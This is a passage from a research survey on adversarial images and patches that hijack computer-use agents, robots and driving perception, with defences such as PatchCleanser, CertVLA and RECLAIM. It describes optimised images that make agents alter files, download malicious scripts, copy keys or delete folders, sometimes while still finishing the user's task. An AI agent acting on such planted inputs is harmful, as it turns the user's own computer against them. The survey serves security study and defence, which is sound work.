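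Text messages alone never achieved this with GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A text message combined with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The image wasn't tested alone, so it isn't clear how much the text contributed. The message used with the image was also different from the optimised text messages. But the text-only attacks had gone through the same kind of search, so the image does seem to have let the attack past defences that text alone couldn't get through.

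The team then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw assistant. The assistant changed the file, and a later message got it to download and run a malicious script. This single demonstration shows that the error caused by an image can lead to an action on a real computer. As with the false label in the household robot's map, the damage can outlast the image, because the assistant will keep loading the altered file until someone corrects it.

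### Commands hidden in the pixels

An attacker can also take an ordinary-looking picture with no readable text and optimise its pixels until the model outputs the desired command. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents such pictures, called malicious image patches, designed to attack agents that control an operating system. An attacker could share one on social media or distribute it as desktop wallpaper, which would appear whenever the agent took a screenshot of the desktop.

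Many of these agents process the screenshot before the model receives it. A screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and other items and lists them in text, and the agent then shrinks the image to fit the model. The pattern has to survive both steps. In simplified form, the attacker looks for:

$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}\Big(f\big(p,\;q(\tilde{s}+\delta)\big),\;y\Big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad g(s+\delta)=g(s)$$

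*s* is the screenshot, *s̃* is that screenshot with the numbered boxes, *q* is the resizing step, *p* is all the text the model receives and *f* is the model. The loss 𝓛 measures how far the model's output is from *y*, a short program that carries out the attack. The limit ε applies to each colour value separately, and δ is zero outside the attacker's part of the screen. The condition on the right requires the screen parser *g* to give the same result as before, because new or moved boxes could spoil the attack.

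The patch method of Aichberger and colleagues needs white-box access to the model. They report that their patches worked with new user requests, new screen layouts and several agents, including when the agent came across the patch in the middle of a harmless task. They also warn that a patch could spread by itself if it made each agent share the post that contained it.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a more restricted attacker, an advertiser or seller on a legitimate website. The attacker could change only a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advert, and wanted the agent to click a target the attacker had chosen. An image generator produced a natural-looking picture, and an optimiser added small changes to its darkest pixels, where people are less likely to notice them.

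Dai and colleagues explain the influence of such a small region by the way a model divides its attention. The weight on tile *i* is:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

In this formula, *q* is a vector representing the content being searched for, *kᵢ* is a vector for the tile and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights always add up to 1, so more attention for the advert means less for the rest of the page. For example, a 300-pixel square covers about 10% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot. If the exponent is 4 higher for every tile inside the square than for the tiles outside it, the square receives about 86% of the attention.

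Dai and colleagues tested four open models on 163 tasks from real websites, using SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action in words and then matches the description to an item on the page. With optimised pixels in one region of the page, the model described the attacker's chosen action in 95% to 98% of cases, and the agent also selected the matching item in 70% to 97%. Written instructions in the same region succeeded at both steps in only 4% to 27% of cases. Optimised pixels worked much better than readable text on these open models, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite on closed ones. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues had white-box access and didn't search for the most effective wording.

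The test used recorded screenshots and scored only the next action, so no real page responded to a wrong click. Optimising each image took about an hour and used the attacked model, the page and the user's request. An advertiser could work from copies of an open model and the page, but would have to guess the request.

The evidence that people wouldn't notice the pictures is also limited. Thirty volunteers compared pairs of screenshots and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked the new attack in 22 of 300 comparisons, but the other screenshot always contained an older, more obvious attack. The test therefore shows that the new pictures were less conspicuous than the older ones, not that they looked normal.

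### From 600 attempts to 122 successes

*AgentHijack* tests what optimised images can make agents do on a computer. Liu and colleagues combined 15 malicious goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, giving 120 cases for each of five open models, or 600 in total. The goals included copying a private key, editing a settings file, deleting a folder and stopping a security service. The agents ran on resettable virtual machines.

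The researchers measured success at three stages. The text rate is the share of cases in which the model's output contained the attacker's whole command. The action rate is the share in which the parser recognised the attacker's action of opening a terminal (a window for typing commands) and entering the command. The end-to-end rate is the share in which a check of the virtual machine found the intended change, such as a missing folder.

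| Model | Command in the output | Accepted as an action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The attack produced the command in 507 cases, led to an accepted action in 282 and changed the computer in 122. The smallest model accounted for 67 of those 122 successes. Without that model, the end-to-end success rate falls to 11.5%.

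A study that measured only the model's output would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable of the five, but no attack on it succeeded. Many of the driving experiments measure only the model's output.

### What stopped the attacks

Some of the loss between the first two stages occurred because the team had optimised the images on saved screenshots, and a live page can crop, compress or slightly shift them. The models also failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same clicks.

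It's hard to tell how much the parser contributed, because the paper presents the 84.5% as a result from live runs in one place and from saved screenshots in another. If it came from saved screenshots, the drop to 47.0% reflects both the switch to live pages and the loss at the parser.

Between the second and third stages, the agent chose the right action but failed to carry it out. Sometimes it typed into the wrong window, did steps in the wrong order or left out part of the command. In other cases, the computer's settings prevented the change.

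Most of these obstacles are ordinary mistakes, not defences. When Cao and colleagues tested UI-TARS on VPI-Bench, it was likewise susceptible to the attacks but not capable enough to complete the malicious tasks. An agent that gets better at its normal work might therefore also get better at carrying out an attacker's commands. The two Qwen models don't fit a simple version of this prediction, since the smaller one was much easier to attack, but neither is nearly as capable as the best current agents.

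### How realistic was the setting?

The controls in *AgentHijack* are good evidence that the optimised pattern caused the effect. Harmless pictures of the same size never triggered the attack, and random patterns didn't reliably produce the command.

The patches were also sensitive to position. In a separate test, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 cases at its original place on the page and in none of 96 cases at eight other positions. A different window size or an extra line of text above the image might shift it enough to stop the attack. Aichberger and colleagues found that their patches worked on new screen layouts, but a change elsewhere on the screen isn't necessarily as disruptive as moving the patch itself.

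Liu and colleagues made each patch with white-box access to the model they attacked, so their results don't show whether the patches transfer to other models. They also let each colour value change by up to about 32 of 255 levels, twice the largest limit in *ADVEDM* and *V-Attack*. A person might notice changes of that size in a plain picture.

The user tasks also helped the attacker. All four required the agent to open a terminal and type something harmless, so the attack didn't have to introduce an unusual action. Judging by the email results in VPI-Bench, an agent asked to book a hotel might have been less likely to open a terminal.

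In some successful runs, the agent carried out the malicious command and then finished the user's task, so a user who saw only the finished work would have no reason to suspect anything.

### Results from the developers' own tests

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each major model, have continued to cover prompt injection in agents, as in the November 2026 card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures published for earlier models show a large improvement during 2026, but they depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

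VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was controlling a screen without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards.

If every attempt on the screen-based agent had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate of 78.6% means that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded easily in others. The rates with and without safeguards would both fit a test of 14 scenarios in which attackers succeeded in 11 without safeguards and eight with them. If the test was that small, the benefit of the safeguards is uncertain.

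Later models resisted attacks much better. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, single attacks on computer use succeeded about 0.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6. The summary gives conflicting figures for another test of the same model, so its numbers may be unreliable. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

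Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also warns that in some circumstances the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

These low rates don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' 47% for Opus 4.7. Their study tested an older model, put the image in the user's message and allowed up to 1,600 attempts with feedback on each one. It didn't test Opus 5 or any later model, so it isn't known whether the improvement would hold against such a persistent attacker. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

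The published figures also don't show how well the models resist altered images specifically. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.6 results are broken down by environment, number of attempts and safeguards, but not by whether the attack used text or an image. The zero for Opus 5 covers browser agents, which may read a page's code as well as a screenshot. A model that has learned to ignore written instructions could still be vulnerable to images like those in *AgentHijack*, which contain no instructions to recognise.

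## Vision-language models and conventional detectors under attack

A computer-use agent needs a model that understands text because it has to read its screen. Designers of cars and robots can often use a conventional detector instead, which can find pedestrians and traffic signs without a language model. Two research teams have compared the options directly. One concluded that vision-language models are inherently more robust, and the other found that they can be just as vulnerable.

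### Three attacks on driving software

The main evidence in favor of vision-language models comes from *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025). Most of the team works at Clemson University or the Technical University of Munich, and MohajerAnsari also co-wrote the Clemson papers on roadside patches. They tested three tasks, each with an attack from an earlier paper: naming a traffic sign, choosing whether to steer left, right or straight ahead, and finding a car.

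The traffic-sign attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) darkens a triangular part of the sign, as if something nearby were casting a shadow. A search program moves the triangle's three corners and keeps the positions that most reduce a classifier's confidence in the right answer. The search uses only the classifier's confidence scores. It fooled two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, on 98.2% and 90.5% of test images respectively, after an average of about 90 to 130 queries per image.

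The steering attack is a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed it with full knowledge of the lane-detection model in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car limits how fast its steering can turn, so at 45 mph one misread camera frame can move it sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The optimiser that designs the stains therefore predicts how the car will respond to each frame, computes what the camera will see next, and searches for a pattern that bends the detected lane in every view. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patch took the car out of its lane more than 97.5% of the time, in less than a second on average.

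*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) attacks car detection with a camouflage texture that covers the whole vehicle. It optimised the texture on simulated images with different sun heights and fog densities, using full access to the detector YOLOv3. The camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, from 0.70 to 0.30. A random texture lowered it only to 0.62. The camouflage also weakened five detectors it wasn't made for. Deformable DETR's score, for example, fell from 0.78 to 0.29, which shows that attacks can transfer well between conventional detectors.

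### What happened to each kind of model

MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained conventional networks and six vision-language models on the same driving images, none of which contained an attack. They then tested both groups on attacked images. None of the three attacks was made for any model in the comparison. The conventional networks did badly:

| Task and attack | Network attacked in the original paper | Network tested here | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
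|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadow | LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | YOLOv5 classifier | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| Signs, shadow | LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | ViT-small | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| Steering, road patch | OpenPilot's lane detector | CLRerNet | 90.9% | 50.5% |
| Finding cars, camouflage | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 detector | 97.0% | 62.3% |

The vision-language models lost less than 8 percentage points of accuracy on average, and no model lost more than 15.8. Their accuracy under attack ranged from 78% to 99%. Conventional networks lost far more accuracy, between 35 and 73 points. The paper's headline range for conventional networks is 33% to 74%, but this appears to mix accuracy with other measures.

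The vision-language models needed the extra training to do the tasks. They named at most 31% of traffic signs correctly before it, while models trained only on signs named 88% to 99% correctly afterwards.

The usual way to protect a conventional network is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It raised the YOLOv5 classifier's accuracy on shadowed signs from 56% to 69%, and ViT-small's from 23% to 60%. But accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 74% for YOLOv5 and 68% for ViT-small. NVILA-8B, the best of the vision-language models, got about 98% of shadowed signs right without adversarial training.

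It isn't clear why the vision-language models did so much better. The transformer design alone can't be the reason, because ViT-small shares it with most of their encoders and did worst of all. Their much larger and more varied training data is a more plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it.

The steering result is less relevant to real driving than the other two. A road patch works by gradually pulling the car sideways over many frames, while the test used a single image and three possible directions. A slight bend in the perceived lane might not change the answer from "straight" to "left", but it could take a real car out of its lane.

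Vision-language models may also be too slow for driving. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say that a driving system's vision software typically takes 250 to 500 milliseconds per image. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and compressing it to save memory made it slower.

### A separate patch for each of eleven models

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Liang, Luo and Yuan compared 11 models, making a separate patch for each with white-box access to that model. The models were three conventional detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors (which look for whatever a text prompt describes), and five vision-language models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

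The patch simulates a square printed on a person's clothes and is meant to stop the model from detecting that person. Each side is half the length of the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so the head and limbs remain visible. For a conventional detector, the optimiser lowers the confidence score for the presence of a person. For an open-vocabulary detector, it lowers the similarity between the image region and the word "person", and for a vision-language model, it lowers the probability of the token that begins the person's bounding box.

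A model counts as finding the person if the area shared by its box and the correct box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size just meet this threshold if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

Any square on someone's chest hides part of the body, so a model might fail because of what the patch covers and not because of its pattern. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested a plain gray square of the same size. They counted only photos in which the model found the person despite the gray square:

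$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i$$

This is the conditional attack success rate. *G* is the set of photos that pass the gray-square test, |*G*| is the number of those photos, and *fᵢ* is 1 if the model fails on photo *i* with the adversarial patch and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a model detects the person in 80 of 100 photos with the gray square. With the adversarial patch, it fails on 40 of those 80 photos and on 18 of the other 20. The plain failure rate is 58%, but this includes 18 photos in which the model also failed with the gray square. Subtracting all 20 gray-square failures gives 38%, which is too low because the patch's pattern could cause new failures in only 80 photos. The conditional rate, calculated from those 80 photos, is 40/80 = 50%.

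The team tested the patches on 331 photos similar to those used to make them, and then on 999 street photos from Waymo. The table gives the conditional rates, and divides those for the first set by type of failure:

| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures, street photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 86.1% |
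| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
| **Open-vocabulary detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.1% |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| **Vision-language models** | | | | | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
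| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 5.8% |

### Do the results show equal vulnerability?

On average, the vision-language models failed 31% of the time and the six detectors 57%. Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors because the ranges of their failure rates largely overlap, at 9.2% to 57.7% for vision-language models and 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors. In the first set of photos, the overlap comes entirely from the open-vocabulary detectors. All three conventional detectors failed more often than any vision-language model, although the smallest gap, four points between RT-DETRv2 and InternVL3-2B, could be due to chance.

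Part of this difference comes from the confidence thresholds. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the team ignored boxes below 0.5 for conventional detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut the failure rate from 61.9% to 34.7% for RT-DETRv2 and from 54.9% to 3.6% for GDINO-Base. A low threshold would normally cause more false alarms, but the test did not penalize them, since every photo contained one person and a single correct box was enough. The best threshold for a real car or robot would depend on how it handles false alarms.

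The vision-language models' failure rates also depended heavily on how the team worded the request. With the same patch, three other wordings of the request to find the person raised MiniCPM-V's failure rate from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. For LFM2.5-VL, other wordings lowered it from 14.3% to about 2%. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two models may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the models.

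The attack was also better suited to some vision-language models than others. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special piece of text, and they produce no box if the patch makes that text unlikely enough. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produce a box, so the attack could succeed only if it happened to move the box far enough. These three had the lowest failure rates, but that may be because the attack was poorly chosen for them. An attacker who knew this would optimise the patch to move the box instead, and Liang and colleagues leave such objectives to future work.

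Some evidence suggests that the vision-language models' bounding boxes were easy to disturb. Qwen3-VL's failure rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6% when the team raised the required match from 0.5 to 0.9. Errors too small to count in the main test could affect a robot that needs a precise position to grasp something.

The patches existed only as digital images, and "physical" in the paper's title refers to the kind of attack it simulates. A printed shirt would crease and look different as the lighting changed. The results also provide little evidence about larger models.

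### A missing box or a misplaced one

A patch can cause three kinds of failure: the model returns no box, puts the box on the patch, or puts it somewhere else. Liang and colleagues consider a missing box the least dangerous because other software can detect it, while a misplaced box looks like a normal answer. They consider a box on the patch the worst case because it directs the system's attention to something the attacker carries. The box is also usually smaller than the person, so software that estimates distance from box size would misjudge it.

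This ranking makes sense for a robot told to fetch a cup that is known to be in the room. If the model finds no cup, the robot can look again or ask for help. A car has no advance information about whether a pedestrian is ahead, so if the model misses one, its output is the same as for an empty road. A misplaced box at least indicates that somebody is nearby, and the car might slow down.

The three models that write coordinates as ordinary text almost always returned a box, but this doesn't show that they detected the person. They were prompted for a person's location and may give one whether or not they detect anybody. Testing them on photos without people would have shown whether they return boxes even when nobody is there.

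The type of failure changed on the street photos, which differ from those used to make the patches. InternVL3 had usually returned no box on the first set. On the street photos, its overall failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but the rate of misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Even without an attack, the model found only 27.6% of pedestrians. The conditional rate leaves out most of these ordinary failures, so a low rate doesn't mean a model is safe to use in a car.

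### Attacks made for one model and tested on another

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Let *E_g*(δ) be the share of images that model *g* gets wrong when the attacker makes the change δ, and let Δ be the set of changes the attacker could make. If the attacker chooses the best change against some other model *f*, then:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}E_g(\delta)\ \geq\ E_g(\delta_f),\qquad \delta_f=\underset{\delta\in\Delta}{\arg\max}\,E_f(\delta)$$

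MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured the effect of a transferred attack, which is a lower bound on the effect of the best possible attack on the model itself. A weak transferred attack therefore doesn't rule out a much stronger one. Liang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the best possible attack, but their optimiser may have missed the best patch, so their rates are also lower bounds.

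The driving study also favored the vision-language models, because its three attacks were known to fool conventional networks. Some of the conventional networks it tested were closely related to those the attacks were made for. The camouflage, for example, was made for YOLOv3 and tested on YOLOv5. A fair comparison would also include attacks developed on vision-language models and transferred to detectors.

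Kong and colleagues tested this more directly by trying the same RAUCA camouflage on the driving model Dolphins. It caused errors in an average of 24% of cases across planning, prediction and perception, compared with 54% for the texture they designed for Dolphins itself. For planning alone, the figures were 14% and 78%. A study that used only RAUCA would have made Dolphins look much more robust than it is. Kong and colleagues' method differs from RAUCA in other ways, so the choice of target model may not explain the whole gap.

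The Clemson laboratory's later work is consistent with this. The laboratory optimised patches by querying Dolphins and two other driving models, and the patches usually made the models recommend a dangerous action.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing every new defence with an adaptive attack, and trying several attacks and scoring each image by the one that works best on it. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 of a set of 10, and another fools it on images 4 to 7, each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 70%.

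Tests meant to be adaptive can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single method worked against all 13, and the team concluded that an adaptive attack needs careful tuning to each defence. Liang and colleagues used the same general objective for every vision-language model, so their test falls short of this standard for the three models that write coordinates as ordinary text.

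An attacker who can't obtain a carmaker's software may have to develop an attack on a different model and transfer it to the car. Most of the altered signs tested on commercial cars failed, and resistance to transferred attacks would make such attempts harder. That resistance offers much less protection to a robot built on an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and optimise against it.

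Evidence on larger models is less direct. Tests of PhysPatch and of written commands on closed models suggest that a weak attack can make even a large model look nearly secure. No published study appears to have tested larger models and conventional detectors on the same task with adaptive attacks designed for each.

### Training a small sign classifier with language

If language training helps a model resist transferred attacks, a smaller network might gain some of the same protection. In August 2026, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, presented LAMDA, a method for doing this. The vision-language model NVILA describes the appearance of each kind of traffic sign in a sentence, and a CLIP-type text encoder turns the descriptions and the signs' names into vectors. The team then trains an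 ordinary classifier to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mu\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$$

𝓛_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers. 𝓛_align pulls the vector for each photo towards the description of the correct sign and away from those of other signs. 𝓛_proto uses similarities between the signs' names, so the classifier learns that two speed limits are more alike than a speed limit and a stop sign. The weights λ and μ are both 1 in the main tests. The finished classifier no longer needs the text, so it runs as fast as before.

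LAMDA improved accuracy under attack by 1 to 13 percentage points in all 24 combinations of four networks, two sign datasets and three attacks (shadows, projected light and printed patches). ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, still well below the 98% that NVILA-8B achieved on shadowed signs in the earlier study, so the small network seems to have gained only part of the larger model's robustness.

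The team also trained ResNet-18 with vectors from irrelevant text. Its accuracy on shadowed signs was 6.4 points lower than the ordinary classifier's, so the benefit doesn't come just from adding terms to the training. But the irrelevant text may have actively interfered with the network's training. Describing similarity using only images would have better tested whether language itself helps.

For a physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, using the patch method from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and gave the photos to four networks. The networks were right in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and 12 of 16 with LAMDA. The result is encouraging, but the 16 cases come from only four views of one sign, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the improvement.

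All the attacked images and patches were made for fixed target models, not for the networks tested. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call this setting "inherently transfer-based" and leave adaptive attacks with direct access to the network for future work. LAMDA's results therefore share the limitation of the 2025 study. They show better resistance to attacks made for other networks, but an attacker with access to the new classifier might still find an attack that works.

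### Attacks that depend on reading

Even if older attacks work less well on vision-language models, these models may be vulnerable to additional attacks. The two comparisons cannot show how much risk the ability to read text adds, because none of the attacks they test uses readable words. Guesmi and Shafique write that vision-language models inherit the weaknesses of their encoders and add new ones in the connection between images and language.

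CHAI's signs exploit a model's ability to follow written instructions. A conventional sign classifier with 43 categories lacks this ability, although it can mistake one sign for another. Printed labels can still mislead a detector whose image encoder has learned to read, as they did with RegionCLIP.

Text may play a part even in attacks that aren't designed to use it. Liang and colleagues noticed that patches optimised against vision-language models contained shapes resembling text, while those optimised against detectors had fine, dense patterns. They didn't test whether the models processed the shapes as text.

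Because an attacker can choose the method, better resistance to one kind of attack doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Suppose a shadow fools a conventional network 40% of the time and a vision-language model 8% of the time, but a written sign fools the vision-language model 80% of the time. An attacker who can put up a sign would succeed more often against the vision-language model.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that a car could run a vision-language model alongside its existing perception software. The benefit would depend on what the car does when the two disagree, which the researchers didn't test. If the car slows down whenever either one reports a pedestrian, an attacker has to fool both to hide somebody, but only one to make the car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

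## Defences against patches and altered images

Most published defences keep a robot's or car's existing model and try to stop a patch from affecting it. They can act on the image before the model receives it, on the vectors inside the model, or on the model's training. Only certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output.

### Proving an answer with masks

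*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against a patch whose location is unknown by covering each place it could be, one at a time.

As a small example, take a strip of six pixels instead of an image, and an attacker who can change any two neighbouring pixels. The patch then has five possible positions, and three masks are enough to cover them all:

| Mask | Pixels hidden | Patch positions fully covered |
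|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4, 4–5 |
| C | 4–6 | 4–5, 5–6 |

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch on pixels 1 and 2 makes the classifier label it "cat". The software runs the classifier once with each mask. Mask A hides the patch, so the label is "dog", but masks B and C leave it visible, so the label is "cat". A majority vote would wrongly give "cat", so the software tests the minority label by keeping mask A in place and adding the other masks in turn. The label is "dog" every time because mask A still hides the patch, and the software accepts it.

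Now suppose the patch is on pixels 4 and 5. Masks B and C both hide it, and only mask A gives "cat". When the software keeps A and adds B, the answer changes to "dog". This disagreement shows that "cat" can't be trusted, so the software returns the majority answer, "dog".

The proof needs one condition. The classifier *F* must give the right answer *y* for the unaltered picture *x* under every pair of masks:

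$$F(x\odot m_0\odot m_1)=y\qquad\text{for all masks } m_0,m_1$$

No patch of the stated size can then make the final answer wrong. At least one of the first answers is right, because one mask hides the patch. The second round rejects any wrong minority answer, because one of the added masks hides the patch. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and passes the second round. This argument doesn't depend on the patch's content, so the proof also covers an attacker who has the model and knows the defence.

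On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered photos correctly. It was guaranteed to classify 62.1% of photos correctly whatever an attacker did with a square patch covering 2% of the image. Confirming this guarantee for a photo requires the correct label, so a developer can do it for test photos but not for a new image from a robot's camera. The guarantee also fails if the masks PatchCleanser places over the image can hide the object.

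With *n* masks, PatchCleanser may need as many as *n*² predictions. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round in which every possible patch lies under *k* overlapping masks. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly *k* times, the software returns that label. The number of predictions then grows in proportion to the number of masks, and the paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. However, the count may not be enough, because an attacker who controls the predictions where the patch is still visible might make a wrong label appear exactly *k* times too. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to rule this out.

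### From labels to movements

A robot arm's movements rarely agree exactly, because hiding part of the picture usually changes them a little even without an attack. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore replace exact agreement with a tolerance. The model predicts a short series of movements *Aᵢ* with mask *i* in place, and then another series *Aᵢⱼ* for each added mask *j*. The software accepts *Aᵢ* if:

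$$\max_{j}\ \frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon}\ \leq\ \tau$$

Here *d* is the average difference between the two series, and *Qᵢⱼ* is the 95th percentile of the difference that the same pair of masks causes without an attack. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and τ is the tolerance. If no mask passes, the robot uses the prediction with the smallest recorded disagreement, and the run loses its certificate.

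The defence guarantees that every movement in a certified run is close to one the model would have predicted with the patch erased, because one of the added masks must hide the patch. This does not ensure that the robot will complete its task. The chosen movement may still come from an image that shows the patch, and an attacker could shift each movement slightly within the tolerance. The movement predicted with the patch erased can also be wrong, for example if the masks hide the cup. The proof extends to completing the task only under the extra assumption that movements this close to the patch-free ones always lead to success.

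The team set τ so that at least half of attack-free runs should be certified. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but give a weaker guarantee for each. The patch must also fit inside a fixed-size square in every camera image. A camera on the robot's wrist may get so close to a small sticker that the sticker appears larger than this limit.

In simulation under patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of LIBERO tasks, all with a certificate. π0 completed 83.5%, and 61.8% were both completed and certified. The results table has no rates for undefended robots, so it doesn't show how much the defence helped. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by some of the same researchers, π0 completed 83.5% to 86% of tasks with a patch in view and no defence. OpenVLA-OFT's 94% is well above the 76.5% it completed in that paper without an attack, so some of the gain probably comes from its extra training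 on masked images.

On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. When the defence was used against the patch, it succeeded in six of ten, and three of those successes were certified. With only ten trials, the two extra successes could easily be due to chance.

The main results don't include the defence's delay or the success rate of defended robots when they are not under attack. One setting used an 8 × 8 grid of masks, which requires between 65 and 4,160 masked predictions per decision. At OpenVLA's rate of about six predictions a second, 65 in a row would take about 11 seconds. A computer can process several masked images at once, and the robot can carry out several movements per decision, but the defence would still require a lot of computation.

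### Finding and covering the patch during a task

A defence that tries to locate the patch can cover it with fewer predictions but offers no guarantee. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses signals that OpenVLA already produces. Patches tend to attract the model's attention, but so do the gripper and the objects it handles. The software therefore uses the joint angles to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and discounts attention there. It treats up to five other areas that hold the model's attention over time as possible patches.

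For each suspect area, the software tries nine edits, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It prefers edits that draw the model's attention away from the area and make the model more certain of its next movement. A different type of edit must also leave attention on the rest of the scene about the same. If no edit passes, the software leaves the image unchanged. It repeats this search every 20 steps and normally keeps the chosen edit in between.

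Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA 240 times in simulation under each of four attacks:

- **UADA:** success rose from 0% to 52.9%.
- **EDPA:** success rose from 3.3% to 53.8%.
- **The patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch*:** success rose from 0% to 54.6%.
- **UPA, which pushes the arm in the wrong direction:** success rose from 8.8% to 38.3%.

Without a patch, the defence barely lowered OpenVLA's success rate, from 68.8% to 67.5%. It did more harm on long tasks, where it cut success from 53% to 28% with a harmless grey square in view. The benefit was also small on another model, NORA, which completed 37.1% of tasks under UADA without the defence and 40.1% with it.

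Steps took an average of 549 milliseconds with the defence and 265 without it, but a step with a full search took 5.9 seconds. A simulator can wait that long, but a physical robot would have to stand still or continue with an old command after every 20 steps.

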